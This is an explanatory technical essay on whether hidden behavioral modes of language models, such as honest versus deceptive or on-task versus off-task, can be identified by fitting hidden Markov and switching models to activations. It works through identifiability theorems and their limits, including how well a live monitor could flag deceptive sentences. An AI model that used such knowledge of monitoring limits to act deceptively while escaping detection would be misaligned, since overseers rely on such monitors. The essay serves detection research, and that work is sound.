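# Can hidden behavioral modes of language models be identified from their activations?

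## What it means to identify a hidden mode from activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have begun to fit statistical models with a few hidden states to these activations. They often interpret the states as behavioral modes, or ways the network may be behaving, such as honest or deceptive, on-task or off-task. Economists have used these statistical methods since the 1980s to tell recessions from expansions. How much these methods reveal about a language model depends partly on theorems and partly on assumptions about the network that are harder to check.

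In a typical study, a network writes long answers to several thousand math problems, and a researcher saves the vector of numbers it has just computed at the end of each sentence. A program then uses these vectors to assign each sentence one of four labels and tabulates how often each label follows each of the others. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, arrived at four regimes in roughly this way. What would have to be true of the network for "it passed through four hidden states" to be a correct description of it? The labels alone don't settle this, because a program asked for four states will generally return four, whatever the data.

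Economists have had the same doubt about recessions. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) describes two views. In the first, a recession is only a run of unusually bad shocks, and dividing history into recessions and expansions is an essentially arbitrary way to summarize it. In the second, different forces occasionally take over, and the economy follows different dynamics while they last. Similarly, a "deceptive mode" could be a run of sentences that happen to resemble each other, or a stretch of text during which the network computes its next sentence by a different rule.

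### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the network starts with an embedding, a vector that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token; an activation sequence is a series of these vectors over a text. Because the layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, the vector at the end of a sentence can carry some information from everything before it, which makes it a natural place to sample. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues,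 2026), for example, uses the vector at the final token of each sentence, from a single layer per network.

The individual coordinates of these vectors have no special meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. A statistical fit with a freely estimated covariance matrix doesn't depend on the choice of axes either, but a fit restricted to diagonal covariances to save parameters does. At 4,096 dimensions, a free covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries per regime, so researchers usually compress each vector to a far shorter one before fitting. The choice of compression is therefore part of the model.

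### From mixtures to switching dynamics

Suppose the compression goes all the way down to one number per sentence, $y_t$ for sentence $t$. The simplest model with hidden states is a mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of $K$ distributions and the record does not include which one. Call the unrecorded choice the regime, $s_t$. With two regimes and Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the density of an observation is

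$$p(y_t) = \pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(y_t;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(y_t;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of sentences in regime $k$ and the $k$-th Gaussian is that regime's emission distribution, the distribution of the observation given the regime. Let the means be 0 and 2, both variances 1 and the shares equal. A sentence then turns up with $y_t = 1.5$. The density at that point is $e \approx 2.72$ times higher under regime 2 than under regime 1, so by Bayes' rule the probability of regime 2 is $2.72/3.72$, or 0.73.

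A mixture model ignores order; shuffle the sentences and nothing changes. A hidden Markov model adds a rule for how regimes follow each other,

$$P(s_t = j \mid s_{t-1} = i) = P_{ij},$$

and keeps the assumption that observations are independent once the regimes are given. The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is the persistence of regime $i$, the probability of staying put. Let it be 0.9 for both regimes, and suppose the previous sentence was certainly in regime 1. The odds of regime 2 before looking at the new sentence are now 1 to 9, and the same observation, $y_t = 1.5$, yields a probability of only 0.23. Nothing about the activation or the emission distributions has changed.

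In both models a regime is a place: activations in regime 2 lie around 2. A Markov-switching model makes it a rule of motion instead,

$$y_t = a_k\,y_{t-1} + b_k + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{with } k = s_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The regime now sets how each observation depends on the one before. For vectors, a matrix replaces $a$. The difference can be total. Take $b = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ in both regimes, with $a = 0.9$ in regime 1 and $a = -0.9$ in regime 2. In the long run the values of $y_t$ form a single bell curve around zero, with variance $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.3$, whatever path the regimes took. Someone who fits a mixture to the individual values has nothing to find. A plot of each value against the previous one shows the two regimes immediately, as two crossing lines.

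A switching dynamical system applies the same idea to a low-dimensional continuous state $z_t$, which the researcher may observe only through another mapping. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) analyzes the version in which the observation is $x_t = f(z_t)$ plus noise and $f$ is also unknown. Harrasse and colleagues use the same name for a simpler model, in which they compress the activations and treat the compressed vectors as the observed $z_t$.

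### How the fitting works

If the regimes were known, we could estimate the parameters by averaging the observations in each regime and counting the transitions, and if the parameters were known, we could infer the regimes with Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximization alternates between these two steps. It starts from a guess at the parameters, computes the probability of each regime at each step in the data, re-estimates the parameters with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. The likelihood, which is the probability density of the data under the fitted parameters, never falls from one round to the next. In *Markov Switching Models*, Kole (2010) fits two regimes, calm and volatile, to 1,540 weekly stock returns. Starting from a persistence of 0.80 for both regimes, the algorithm stops after 48 rounds at 0.977 and 0.948. Kole also warns that the result may be a local maximum and may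 depend on the starting values.

The regime probabilities are hard to compute directly because each one is a sum over every possible path of regimes. With four regimes and fifty sentences there are $4^{50}$ paths, about $10^{30}$. The forward-backward algorithm uses the Markov property to avoid summing over them one by one. One pass updates four running probabilities from the first sentence to the last, another computes similar quantities from the last to the first, and combining them gives the exact regime probabilities. The number of multiplications grows with $K^2T$ for $K$ regimes and $T$ sentences, and $K^2T$ is 800 here.

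The forward pass alone gives the filtered probability of a regime, which is its probability given the past and present. Both passes together give the smoothed probability, which is its probability given the whole sequence. The two can differ a lot. In the hidden Markov example, the filtered probability of regime 2 was 0.23. The smoothed probability is 0.03 if the next sentence is certainly in regime 1 and 0.73 if it is certainly in regime 2. In Kole's fitted stock-market model, the probability of the calm regime in the eighth week is 0.92 given returns up to that week and 0.26 given the full series.

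For language models, the choice between filtered and smoothed probabilities matters in two ways. A monitor that runs while the network is still writing can only use filtered probabilities, so a segmentation made afterwards with smoothed ones overstates how well the monitor would do. Smoothed probabilities also invalidate a test of how well the regime at sentence $t$ predicts sentence $t+1$, because they are computed using sentence $t+1$. Harrasse and colleagues state that their regime labels come from smoothed probabilities. Carson and Reisizadeh define theirs as conditional on the past but credit forward-backward inference, so it is unclear which kind they used.

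### The definition of identifiability

Everything so far concerns how to get an answer. Identifiability concerns whether there is only one to get. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, give the standard definition. A model is a family of probability distributions $\mathbb{P}_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of the parameters. It is strictly identifiable if

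$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_\theta \neq \mathbb{P}_{\theta'},$$

in other words, if the map from parameters to data distributions is one-to-one. The definition presupposes exact knowledge of the distribution, as if from infinitely many observations.

Renumbering the hidden regimes doesn't change the distribution of the data, so a model with $K$ regimes has at least $K!$ equivalent parameter settings (24 for four regimes). No such model is therefore strictly identifiable. The useful notion is identifiability up to relabeling, which means that any two parameter settings that give the same distribution of the data differ only in how the regimes are numbered.

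Worse failures exist. In a mixture with no restriction on the shapes of the emission distributions, as Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, note, one cannot recover the individual distributions from their weighted sum without further information. It is easy to see why. Take any density $p$ and any function $g$ that integrates to zero and never exceeds $p$ in absolute value. Then

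$$p = \tfrac12(p+g) + \tfrac12(p-g),$$

and every choice of $g$ gives a different pair of "regimes" that fits the data perfectly. In the two-Gaussian example it is the assumption of bell curves that rules all but one of these out. The researcher made that assumption; the activations did not supply it.

Counting parameters is not enough to show that a model can be identified. Allman and colleagues cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. The model has 14 parameters, and the possible distributions of four such variables fill a space of 15 dimensions. But the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so whole curves of parameter settings lead to the same distribution.

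Even when the parameters are uniquely determined, it may not be possible to recover the regime of each sentence. In the mixture example, someone who knew the exact means, variances and shares would still have to guess where the two bell curves overlap, and the best possible rule would mislabel about 16% of all sentences. More data makes the parameter estimates more precise but doesn't lower this error rate. Lowering it requires better-separated regimes or information from neighboring sentences.

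### Four questions that are easy to run together

Harrasse and colleagues hypothesize a regime that persists, governs how the activations evolve and is "identifiable from observed activation trajectories." In the technical sense, "identifiable" means only that unlimited data would single out one answer. Identifiability is a property of the family of models, so a mathematician can prove or refute it before anyone records an activation.

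Identifiability does not guarantee that a researcher can estimate the answer from the data at hand. Two Gaussian regimes whose means differ by a hundredth of a standard deviation are identifiable, but telling them apart would take an impractically large number of sentences. Even when the means are further apart, the algorithm can stop at a poor local maximum. No estimator can recover non-identifiable parameters, however, which is why Allman and colleagues call identifiability a prerequisite of statistical inference but keep it separate from inference itself.

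Uniqueness theorems assume that the fitted family of models contains the true process. When it doesn't, the model is misspecified and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. For example, fitting two Gaussians to a large sample from a single skewed population will typically produce precise estimates of two regimes that don't exist.

Even if the regimes are unique, well estimated and correctly specified, they are only numbered 1 to $K$. A label like "deceptive" has to come from another source, usually a person who reads the sentences in each regime. A regime could meet all three conditions and only track whether a sentence contains an equation.

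### Why "hidden" means something different in a language model

In most of the fields where these models were developed, part of the process can't be observed. For example, nobody records every decision that makes up a recession. With a language model, anyone who has the weights (the numbers fixed in training) can save every intermediate result. The weights and the text so far determine the activations. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the only random step is sampling one of them to add to the text.

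If a model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt should in theory produce the same sequence of activations every time. In practice, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that limited numerical precision can make such runs diverge, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same lack of reproducibility in commercial services. This makes replication harder, but there is no reason to look for behavioral modes in rounding errors.

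Activations can also determine the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, different prompts lead to different activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no exception, and the paper's algorithm reconstructs the exact text from the activations at a layer. The proof requires smooth components, and deliberate choices such as rounding the activations coarsely can break the result. Where the result holds, the text and the activations determine each other, so any regime in the network's computation is a function of the text so far.

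The noise term $\varepsilon_t$ in a switching model therefore stands for the tokens sampled since the previous sentence, the information lost in compression, and any error in the fitted rule, rather than noise inside the network. Likewise, a probability of 0.73 for regime 2 reflects what the compressed vector and the fitted model leave open, and does not imply uncertainty within the network. The "data distribution" in the definition of identifiability also depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. Infinite data means infinitely many answers to that mix of prompts, and a different mix could have different regimes.

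"Hidden" here means unlabeled. The record contains the complete computation but no labels showing which sentences were deceptive or off-task. Unlike economists, researchers can also restart the network from any sentence, sample a hundred continuations, or overwrite an activation and see what the network writes next.

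## When a hidden Markov model has only one solution

Suppose a researcher reduces each sentence's activation to a yes or a no, for instance by checking whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold, and finds "yes" in 55% of sentences. Two equally common regimes with "yes" rates of 0.8 and 0.3 would produce that figure, but so would two with rates of 0.7 and 0.4, or a single regime with a rate of 0.55. More sentences would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. A hidden Markov model of the same data can still have exactly one solution because it also uses the order of the sentences.

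### What single observations can settle

Without time order, a unique solution requires assuming a shape for the distributions, such as the bell curves in the two-Gaussian example. Teicher's *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (1963) proved that all finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable. Yakowitz and Spragins extended the result to multivariate normal distributions in 1968, according to *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions*.

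This is because normal densities are linearly independent: no normal density is a weighted sum of finitely many others, even if some weights are negative. Suppose two different mixtures had the same density. Subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of distinct normal densities that equals zero everywhere. Far enough out in the right-hand tail, the density with the largest variance (or, among equals, the largest mean) exceeds all the others by an arbitrarily large factor, so its weight must be zero. The same argument then removes the next density, and so on until no weights are left, which contradicts the assumption that the mixtures differed. Tallis and Chesson (1982) explain in *Identifiability of Mixtures* that linear independence also determines whether mixtures from other families are identifiable. Yes-or-no distributions are not linearly independent, since one with a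 rate of 0.55 is an equal mixture of two with rates of 0.8 and 0.3.

The Gaussian theorem only helps if each regime is a single bell curve. A behavioral mode that covers several kinds of sentence could easily produce several clumps of activations. Suppose there are two regimes and the density has three bumps, A, B and C. The distribution of single observations determines the bumps, but not whether B shares a regime with A or with C. Gassiat and colleagues point out that a mixture of this kind is not identifiable, but its hidden Markov counterpart generally is. If the data alternate between long stretches that mix A and B and long stretches of C, then A and B belong to the same regime.

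### What the order of the sentences adds

In the yes/no example, let the regimes be equally common, with "yes" rates $r_1 = 0.8$ and $r_2 = 0.3$ and a persistence of 0.9. Neighboring sentences usually share a regime, so one "yes" makes another more likely. The covariance between consecutive answers (with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0) is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_t, y_{t+1}) = \pi_1\pi_2\,(r_1-r_2)^2\,\lambda = 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.05.$$

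Here $\lambda = P_{11} + P_{22} - 1$ measures how much the current regime affects the next one. Two "yes" answers in a row make up 35.25% of all pairs, compared with 30.25% if the answers were independent.

Pairs of sentences alone don't determine a single solution. Rates of 0.85 and 0.25 with a persistence of 7/9 give the same 55% average and the same covariance as the original model, and therefore the same table of pairs. Adding a third sentence makes it possible to distinguish the two solutions. The covariance between sentences two steps apart is smaller by another factor of $\lambda$, which makes it 0.04 in the original model and 0.028 in the other. Dividing 0.04 by 0.05, the covariance between adjacent sentences, recovers the original model's $\lambda = 0.8$. *Frontiers to the learning of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2023) uses a ratio of this kind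 to estimate the transition matrix, which is the table of the probabilities $P_{ij}$.

The shares of the two regimes come from the average product of three consecutive deviations from the mean $m$,

$$E[(y_1-m)(y_2-m)(y_3-m)] = \lambda^2\,\pi_1\pi_2\,(\pi_2-\pi_1)\,(r_1-r_2)^3.$$

The triple product is zero here, so the regimes must be equally common. The covariance then gives $(r_1-r_2)^2 = 0.25$, so the rates must be $0.55 \pm 0.25$. Together, the mean, two covariances and the triple product determine all four unknowns, except for which regime to call number 1.

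At a persistence of 0.5, $\lambda$ is zero, and all these quantities except the mean are zero too. The sequence then looks exactly like repeated tosses of one coin that lands on "yes" 55% of the time, and all the solutions from the beginning are possible again. When persistence is below 0.5, the regimes tend to alternate, and the negative covariance is just as informative as a positive one.

### The theorem for any emission distribution

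Gassiat and colleagues gave a general result in 2013, much later than Teicher's result. It applies to a stationary chain, meaning one whose regimes have the same probabilities at every step, with a known number of regimes $K$. The emission distributions can have any shape but must be linearly independent, and the transition matrix must have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The distribution of three consecutive observations then determines the transition matrix and every emission distribution, up to relabeling. With two regimes, both conditions are mild, since they require only that the emission distributions differ and that $\lambda$ is not zero.

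The proof looks at three consecutive sentences from the point of view of the middle one. Given the middle regime, the three observations are independent, so their joint density is

$$p(y_1,y_2,y_3) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\,a_i(y_1)\,f_i(y_2)\,b_i(y_3), \qquad b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\,f_j,$$

where $f_i$ is the emission density of regime $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the densities of the previous and the next observation when the middle regime is $i$. If the observations take finitely many values, $p$ is a three-way array, a block of numbers with three indices, and the formula breaks it into $K$ simple pieces.

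A two-way table is a matrix, and a product of matrices $AB$ also equals $(AR)(R^{-1}B)$ for any invertible $R$. This freedom is what allowed two solutions for the table of pairs. Three-way arrays are much more rigid. In the 1970s the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved that the pieces are unique, up to their order and scaling, if

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2K + 2.$$

Here $I_1$ is the largest number such that any $I_1$ of the vectors in the first position are linearly independent, and $I_2$ and $I_3$ are defined the same way for the other positions. Under the conditions of the theorem, all three equal $K$, so their sum, $3K$, is at least $2K+2$ whenever there are two or more regimes. The full-rank condition ensures that the $a_i$ are linearly independent, and likewise the $b_i$.

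Kruskal worked with finite tables. Allman and colleagues recognized that his theorem applies to a wide range of models with hidden classes, and extended it to continuous observations by dividing their range into bins. For hidden Markov models, the decomposition gives the $f_i$ and the $b_i$, and the last step of the proof is to recover the transition matrix from them. Because the $f_i$ are linearly independent, each $b_i$ can be written as a weighted sum of them in only one way, and the weights are row $i$ of the transition matrix.

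Linear independence is impossible if the observations can take fewer values than there are regimes. Four regimes observed through yes-or-no answers are an example. Longer runs can make up for this. Allman and colleagues show that for observations with $\kappa$ possible values, $2k+1$ consecutive observations are enough if

$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1} \geq K,$$

except for a set of parameter settings with zero volume. By this formula, seven consecutive observations suffice for four regimes and yes-or-no answers, and five suffice if there are three possible answers.

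### Weaker conditions and real exceptions

Linear independence can fail even for continuous observations. In finance, a transitional regime may have returns that are a blend of those in calm and turbulent markets. A "hesitant" regime in a language model might produce activations that resemble the honest regime half the time and the deceptive one otherwise. Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, proved that the model is identifiable even with such blends. The emission distributions only have to be distinct, as long as the transition matrix has full rank and the chain is ergodic (it can get from any regime to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle). Their proof uses $2K+1$ consecutive observations instead of three. Under the same conditions the data distribution also determines $K$, although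 this doesn't guarantee that $K$ can be estimated reliably from a finite sample.

The result also covers chains that don't start from their long-run distribution. This is useful for language models, whose answers may well begin differently from how they continue. For these chains, the proof uses a longer run of $(2K+1)(K^2-2K+2)+1$ observations, which is 91 for four regimes, though fewer may be enough.

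The rank condition is a real restriction. Suppose a network is on-task in regime 1 and off-task in regimes 2 and 3, and that while it is off-task a coin toss at each sentence picks between those two:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.1 & 0.45 & 0.45 \\ 0.1 & 0.45 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last two rows are equal, so the rank is 2. Only the average of $f_2$ and $f_3$ affects the data, so any other pair of distributions with the same average fits equally well. This is a special case of a counterexample by Alexandrovich and colleagues. A researcher who fitted three regimes might call regime 2 "confused" and regime 3 "evasive", even though the data support no particular way of splitting the off-task sentences between them. Two nearly equal rows in the estimated transition matrix would be a warning sign.

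Compressing the activations affects some of these conditions but not others. As Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet note, applying any fixed function to each observation leaves the hidden chain and its transition matrix unchanged. So if the full activations follow a hidden Markov model, a ten-number summary of them has the same regimes. In *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA*, Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020) prove identifiability for a hidden Markov model in which an unknown invertible function, such as a neural network, maps underlying variables to the observations. Their proof requires further assumptions about those variables.

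Compressing the activations can make the regimes' emission distributions nearly or exactly equal. Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the directions in which activations vary most, but the regimes may not differ much along those directions. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet treat finding a function that separates the regimes as a substantial part of the estimation problem, because a randomly chosen function may capture very little of the difference.

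### Regimes that are almost unidentifiable

The practical problem is a $\lambda$ close to zero, since real data will hardly ever have a $\lambda$ of exactly zero. In the yes/no example, the standard error of a covariance estimated from $n$ pairs is roughly $0.25/\sqrt{n}$, so about 25 pairs bring it down to 0.05, the size of the covariance itself. If the rates are instead 0.6 and 0.5 and the persistence is 0.55, the overall "yes" rate is still 55%, but the covariance is only 0.00025, and it takes a million pairs to bring the standard error down to that size. We also need the covariance two steps apart to separate $\lambda$ from the difference in rates, and that takes 100 million pairs.

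Rare regimes also require much more data. If the regime with the higher "yes" rate occupies only 1% of sentences, with the original rates and $\lambda = 0.8$, the number of pairs needed rises from 25 to about 11,000. This matters for detecting deception if deception is rare.

Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, worked out how fast the difficulty grows for two regimes and observations with finitely many values. Let both switching probabilities be at least $\delta$, let $|\lambda|$ be at least $\epsilon$, and let the distance between the emission distributions be at least $\zeta$. In the worst case, the error in the estimated emission distributions is of the order

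$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\delta\,\epsilon^2\,\zeta^2}.$$

Abraham and colleagues construct an estimator that achieves this rate and prove that, near the point of failure, no estimator can beat it by more than a constant factor. Halving $\epsilon$ or $\zeta$ therefore multiplies the data needed by 16, and halving $\delta$ multiplies it by four. For the switching probabilities, halving $\zeta$ can multiply the data needed by 64. Earlier experiments had found that expectation-maximization behaves badly for some parameter values. Abraham and colleagues attribute this mainly to those values being close to the unlearnable region. If they are right, a better algorithm wouldn't help much.

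Estimation works far better when the model is well away from the cases where identifiability fails. For such models, De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour (2015), in *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models*, construct estimates of unrestricted emission densities whose error shrinks as fast as it would if the regimes had been observed, apart from a logarithmic factor.

These rates apply when the emission distributions can take any shape. Assuming Gaussian regimes can give a unique answer even when $\lambda$ is zero, because Teicher's theorem does not involve time. But if the fitted rows of the transition matrix are almost equal, the split into regimes comes almost entirely from the Gaussian assumption, and there is little reason to trust the split without independent evidence for that assumption.

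### Exact parameters, wrong labels

As in the two-Gaussian mixture, knowing the parameters exactly still leaves some sentences mislabeled. In the original yes/no example, the best guess from a single answer is regime 1 for "yes" and regime 2 for "no", and it is wrong 25% of the time. Using one neighboring sentence on each side as well lowers the error rate to about 20%, and using two on each side lowers it only to about 18%. A monitor that has only the current sentence and the two before it would be wrong about 22% of the time.

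Gassiat, Kaddouri and Naulet (2023), in *Clustering risk in Non-parametric Hidden Markov and I.I.D. Models*, prove that a longer text can't eliminate the error as long as the emission distributions overlap and every transition has positive probability. For two regimes, the key quantity is the overlap

$$\Lambda = \int \min\big(f_1(y), f_2(y)\big)\,dy,$$

with a sum in place of the integral for yes-or-no answers. In the example $\Lambda = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. The error rate lies between two multiples of $\Lambda$ that depend on the smallest transition probability. With a smallest probability of 0.1 the bounds are very loose, at 0.6% and 45%, but the lower one holds for texts of any length.

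A study's estimates of how often a regime occurs and how long it lasts can therefore be right even when its labels for individual sentences are often wrong. That may be acceptable for comparing two networks, but much less so for flagging a particular sentence as deceptive.

### Independence given the regime

Every uniqueness result above for hidden Markov models assumes that the observations are independent given the regimes. The proof starts by using this assumption to write the density of three sentences as a sum of products. For activations, the assumption means that once we know the current regime, knowing the previous sentence's vector doesn't help us predict the current sentence's vector.

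Transformers violate this condition because attention, the operation that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, can carry the content of one sentence into the vectors of the next. In a long answer about triangles, successive vectors will probably share the components that encode triangles, in every regime. If the yes/no coordinate tracked the topic, consecutive answers would have a positive covariance even in a network with no modes, and the formulas above could still turn that covariance into a persistence and two "yes" rates.

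A researcher can check for this problem by testing whether consecutive vectors within a single fitted regime are still correlated. Some correlation will remain because some labels are wrong, but a strong correlation suggests that the assumption fails. Keeping only every tenth sentence would reduce the carry-over, but it would also replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda^{10}$. A value of 0.8 would fall to 0.11, bringing the regimes much closer to being unidentifiable.

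The other option is to fit a Markov-switching model, which includes the dependence. The three-way argument doesn't carry over directly, because the previous and next observations are no longer independent given the middle regime. In 2009, Allman and colleagues knew of no identifiability theorems for such models.

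## When each regime has its own dynamics

A Markov-switching model can let a topic persist from sentence to sentence in every regime, whereas a hidden Markov model can only represent that persistence through the regimes themselves. For vectors, the linear Gaussian case is

$$z_{t+1} = A_k z_t + b_k + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_k), \qquad k = s_{t+1}.$$

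$z_t$ is the compressed activation at sentence $t$. The matrix $A_k$ determines how much of it carries over to the next sentence, $b_k$ is a constant offset, and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the rule's prediction error.

Two regimes can settle around the same value and differ only in how fast they return to it. In one dimension, the rules $a=0.5$, $b=1$ and $a=0.9$, $b=0.2$ both settle around 2, but a deviation halves within one sentence under the first rule and takes between six and seven under the second. Allowing for such differences requires more parameters. With ten numbers per vector, each regime has 165 parameters; at 4,096 dimensions it would have about 25 million.

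### A mixture of paths

By 2013 an identifiability theorem existed for switching models whose observations take finitely many values. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues proved the first one for nonlinear Gaussian rules in 2023. They treated a whole sequence as one observation and used the older theory of mixtures instead of the three-way arrays used for hidden Markov models. With $K$ regimes and $T$ steps there are $K^T$ possible paths of regimes. Each path has its own density for the sequence, and the data follow a mixture of these densities, weighted by the probabilities of the paths.

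In the crossing-lines example, the two rules multiply the previous value by 0.9 or by $-0.9$ and add normal noise with variance 1. For three consecutive values, the regimes behind the second and third can form four paths. Along each path the three values are jointly normal, because each is a linear function of the one before plus normal noise. The covariance between neighboring values is 4.74 or $-4.74$, depending on the regime, so the four paths give four different three-dimensional bell curves. With a persistence of 0.9, their weights are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45.

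Gaussian mixtures are identifiable, so unlimited data would determine the four curves and their weights. The curves give the rules, and the weights give a persistence of $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 0.9$. The same argument works for linear rules in any dimension, provided the first vector is also normally distributed and no two regimes have the same $A$, $b$ and $\Sigma$.

Identification works even if a fair coin picks the regime at every step. The weights are then all 0.25, but the four curves are as distinct as before. As with Gaussian mixtures, the result in this case is only as reliable as the assumption that the noise is normal.

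### Curved rules

If the rules are nonlinear, the path densities are no longer normal, so their linear independence needs a proof. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues proved it for normal noise whose mean and covariance are analytic functions of the previous vector, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point. Polynomials are analytic, and so are neural networks with smooth activation functions, but networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks, generally aren't.

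The proof starts with two steps and then lengthens the sequence one step at a time. This is difficult because neighboring factors share a variable, as $z_1$ does in $p(z_1)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)$. At values of $z_1$ where two rules make the same prediction, we can't use $z_2$ to tell which rule applied. If two rules made the same predictions over a whole region, the densities of different paths might cancel there. But analytic functions that agree on a region of positive volume agree everywhere, so distinct analytic rules can coincide only on a set of zero volume. For example, the rules $0.9y$ and $-0.9y$ coincide only at zero.

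The distribution of the data then determines the number of regimes, their rules and the probability of every sequence of regimes, up to relabeling. The process that drives the regimes can have any form, including a long memory or probabilities that change over time, as long as it does not depend on the vectors. If it is a stationary Markov chain, the distribution also determines its transition matrix.

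The smoothness condition is probably stricter than necessary. Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, simulated rules that coincide over a whole region and still recovered them well. They also extended the theorem from one previous vector to any fixed number.

The assumption of normal noise seems to matter more. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a wider class of noise distributions, under additional conditions. The researchers also simulated three regimes with skewed noise and fitted a Gaussian switching model with neural-network rules. It assigned 95% of steps to the correct regime when the dynamics were linear but only 38% when they were nonlinear, little better than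 guessing. Their own method, which doesn't assume normal noise, reached 97% on the nonlinear data. The simulated variables also influenced each other within a time step, which the Gaussian model doesn't allow for, so the skewed noise may not be the only reason it failed.

A method can find the right regimes and still get their rules wrong. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues fitted two regimes to monthly records of El Niño and Indian rainfall from 1871 to 2016, and the regimes matched summer and winter. In the model with linear rules, El Niño affected rainfall only in summer, in line with earlier research. The model with nonlinear rules included additional links that climate science has no evidence for so far. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured common cause produced them.

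### A state seen through an unknown mapping

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues study switching dynamical systems in which the state $z_t$ produces the observation $x_t = f(z_t)$ plus noise. They assume that $f$ is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, and that the distribution of the noise is known. If $f$ sends different states to different observations, with negligible exceptions, the data determine the distribution of the state sequence up to an affine transformation $z' = Hz + c$. If $f$ is also continuous and there are no exceptions, the data determine $f$ up to such a transformation too.

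For linear rules it is easy to work out what an affine transformation changes:

$$A'_k = H A_k H^{-1}, \qquad b'_k = H b_k + (I - A'_k)\,c, \qquad \Sigma'_k = H \Sigma_k H^{\top}.$$

The regimes and their transition probabilities stay the same. So do the eigenvalues of $A_k$, so we can still say that deviations fade faster in regime 1 than in regime 2. But a statement like "regime 2 pushes the state along its third coordinate" has no meaning, because another equally good solution has different coordinates. Fixing the coordinates up to order and scale requires more assumptions. In the multi-lag paper, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues assume that the noise is independent across coordinates and that there are two regimes whose noise variances have a different ratio in each coordinate.

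In simulations with a two-dimensional state and three regimes, the 2023 method recovered the regimes almost perfectly, with an F1 score (1 is perfect) of at least 0.996 for observations with 2 to 100 dimensions and 0.988 for small color videos. The error in the estimated rules was about ten times larger for the videos than in the worst of the other cases, so the method can identify regimes accurately while estimating their rules much less accurately. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues warn that the fitting is very sensitive to its settings and prone to collapse, in which the model stops using some of its regimes.

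Some restriction on $f$ or on the states is necessary. An invertible function can stretch an axis so unevenly that a density with two bumps becomes a single bell curve. So without time structure or a restriction on $f$, the data don't even determine the number of regimes, as Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*.

Hälvä and Hyvärinen's hidden Markov nonlinear ICA (independent component analysis) allows any invertible $f$ with as many outputs as inputs but restricts the states more. Given the regime, a state's coordinates must be independent of each other and of earlier states. The proof first uses the hidden Markov theorem to determine the regimes and the distribution of the observations in each. It then compares the log-densities of different regimes to recover the independent coordinates, up to a linear transformation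 in the Gaussian case.

The second stage needs many regimes. For $N$ Gaussian sources, the proof requires at least $2N+1$ regimes, and their number must be known. Ten sources would therefore take 21 regimes, and a model with four regimes could handle only one source. Estimation can also be inaccurate even when the model is identifiable. In simulations of identifiable models with five sources, 11 regimes and 100,000 time steps, Hälvä and Hyvärinen recovered the regimes almost perfectly when the mapping was linear. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the mapping was a two-layer network and 68% when it was a four-layer one.

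For activations, the lack of memory is the bigger problem, as it is for an ordinary hidden Markov model.

### When the state influences the switches

All these theorems assume that the regimes evolve on their own. In a language model, this is hard to believe. A network that has just written two contradictory results may be more likely to start checking its work, and the contradiction is in the text that its activations encode. Recurrent switching allows for this by making the transition probabilities depend on the previous state:

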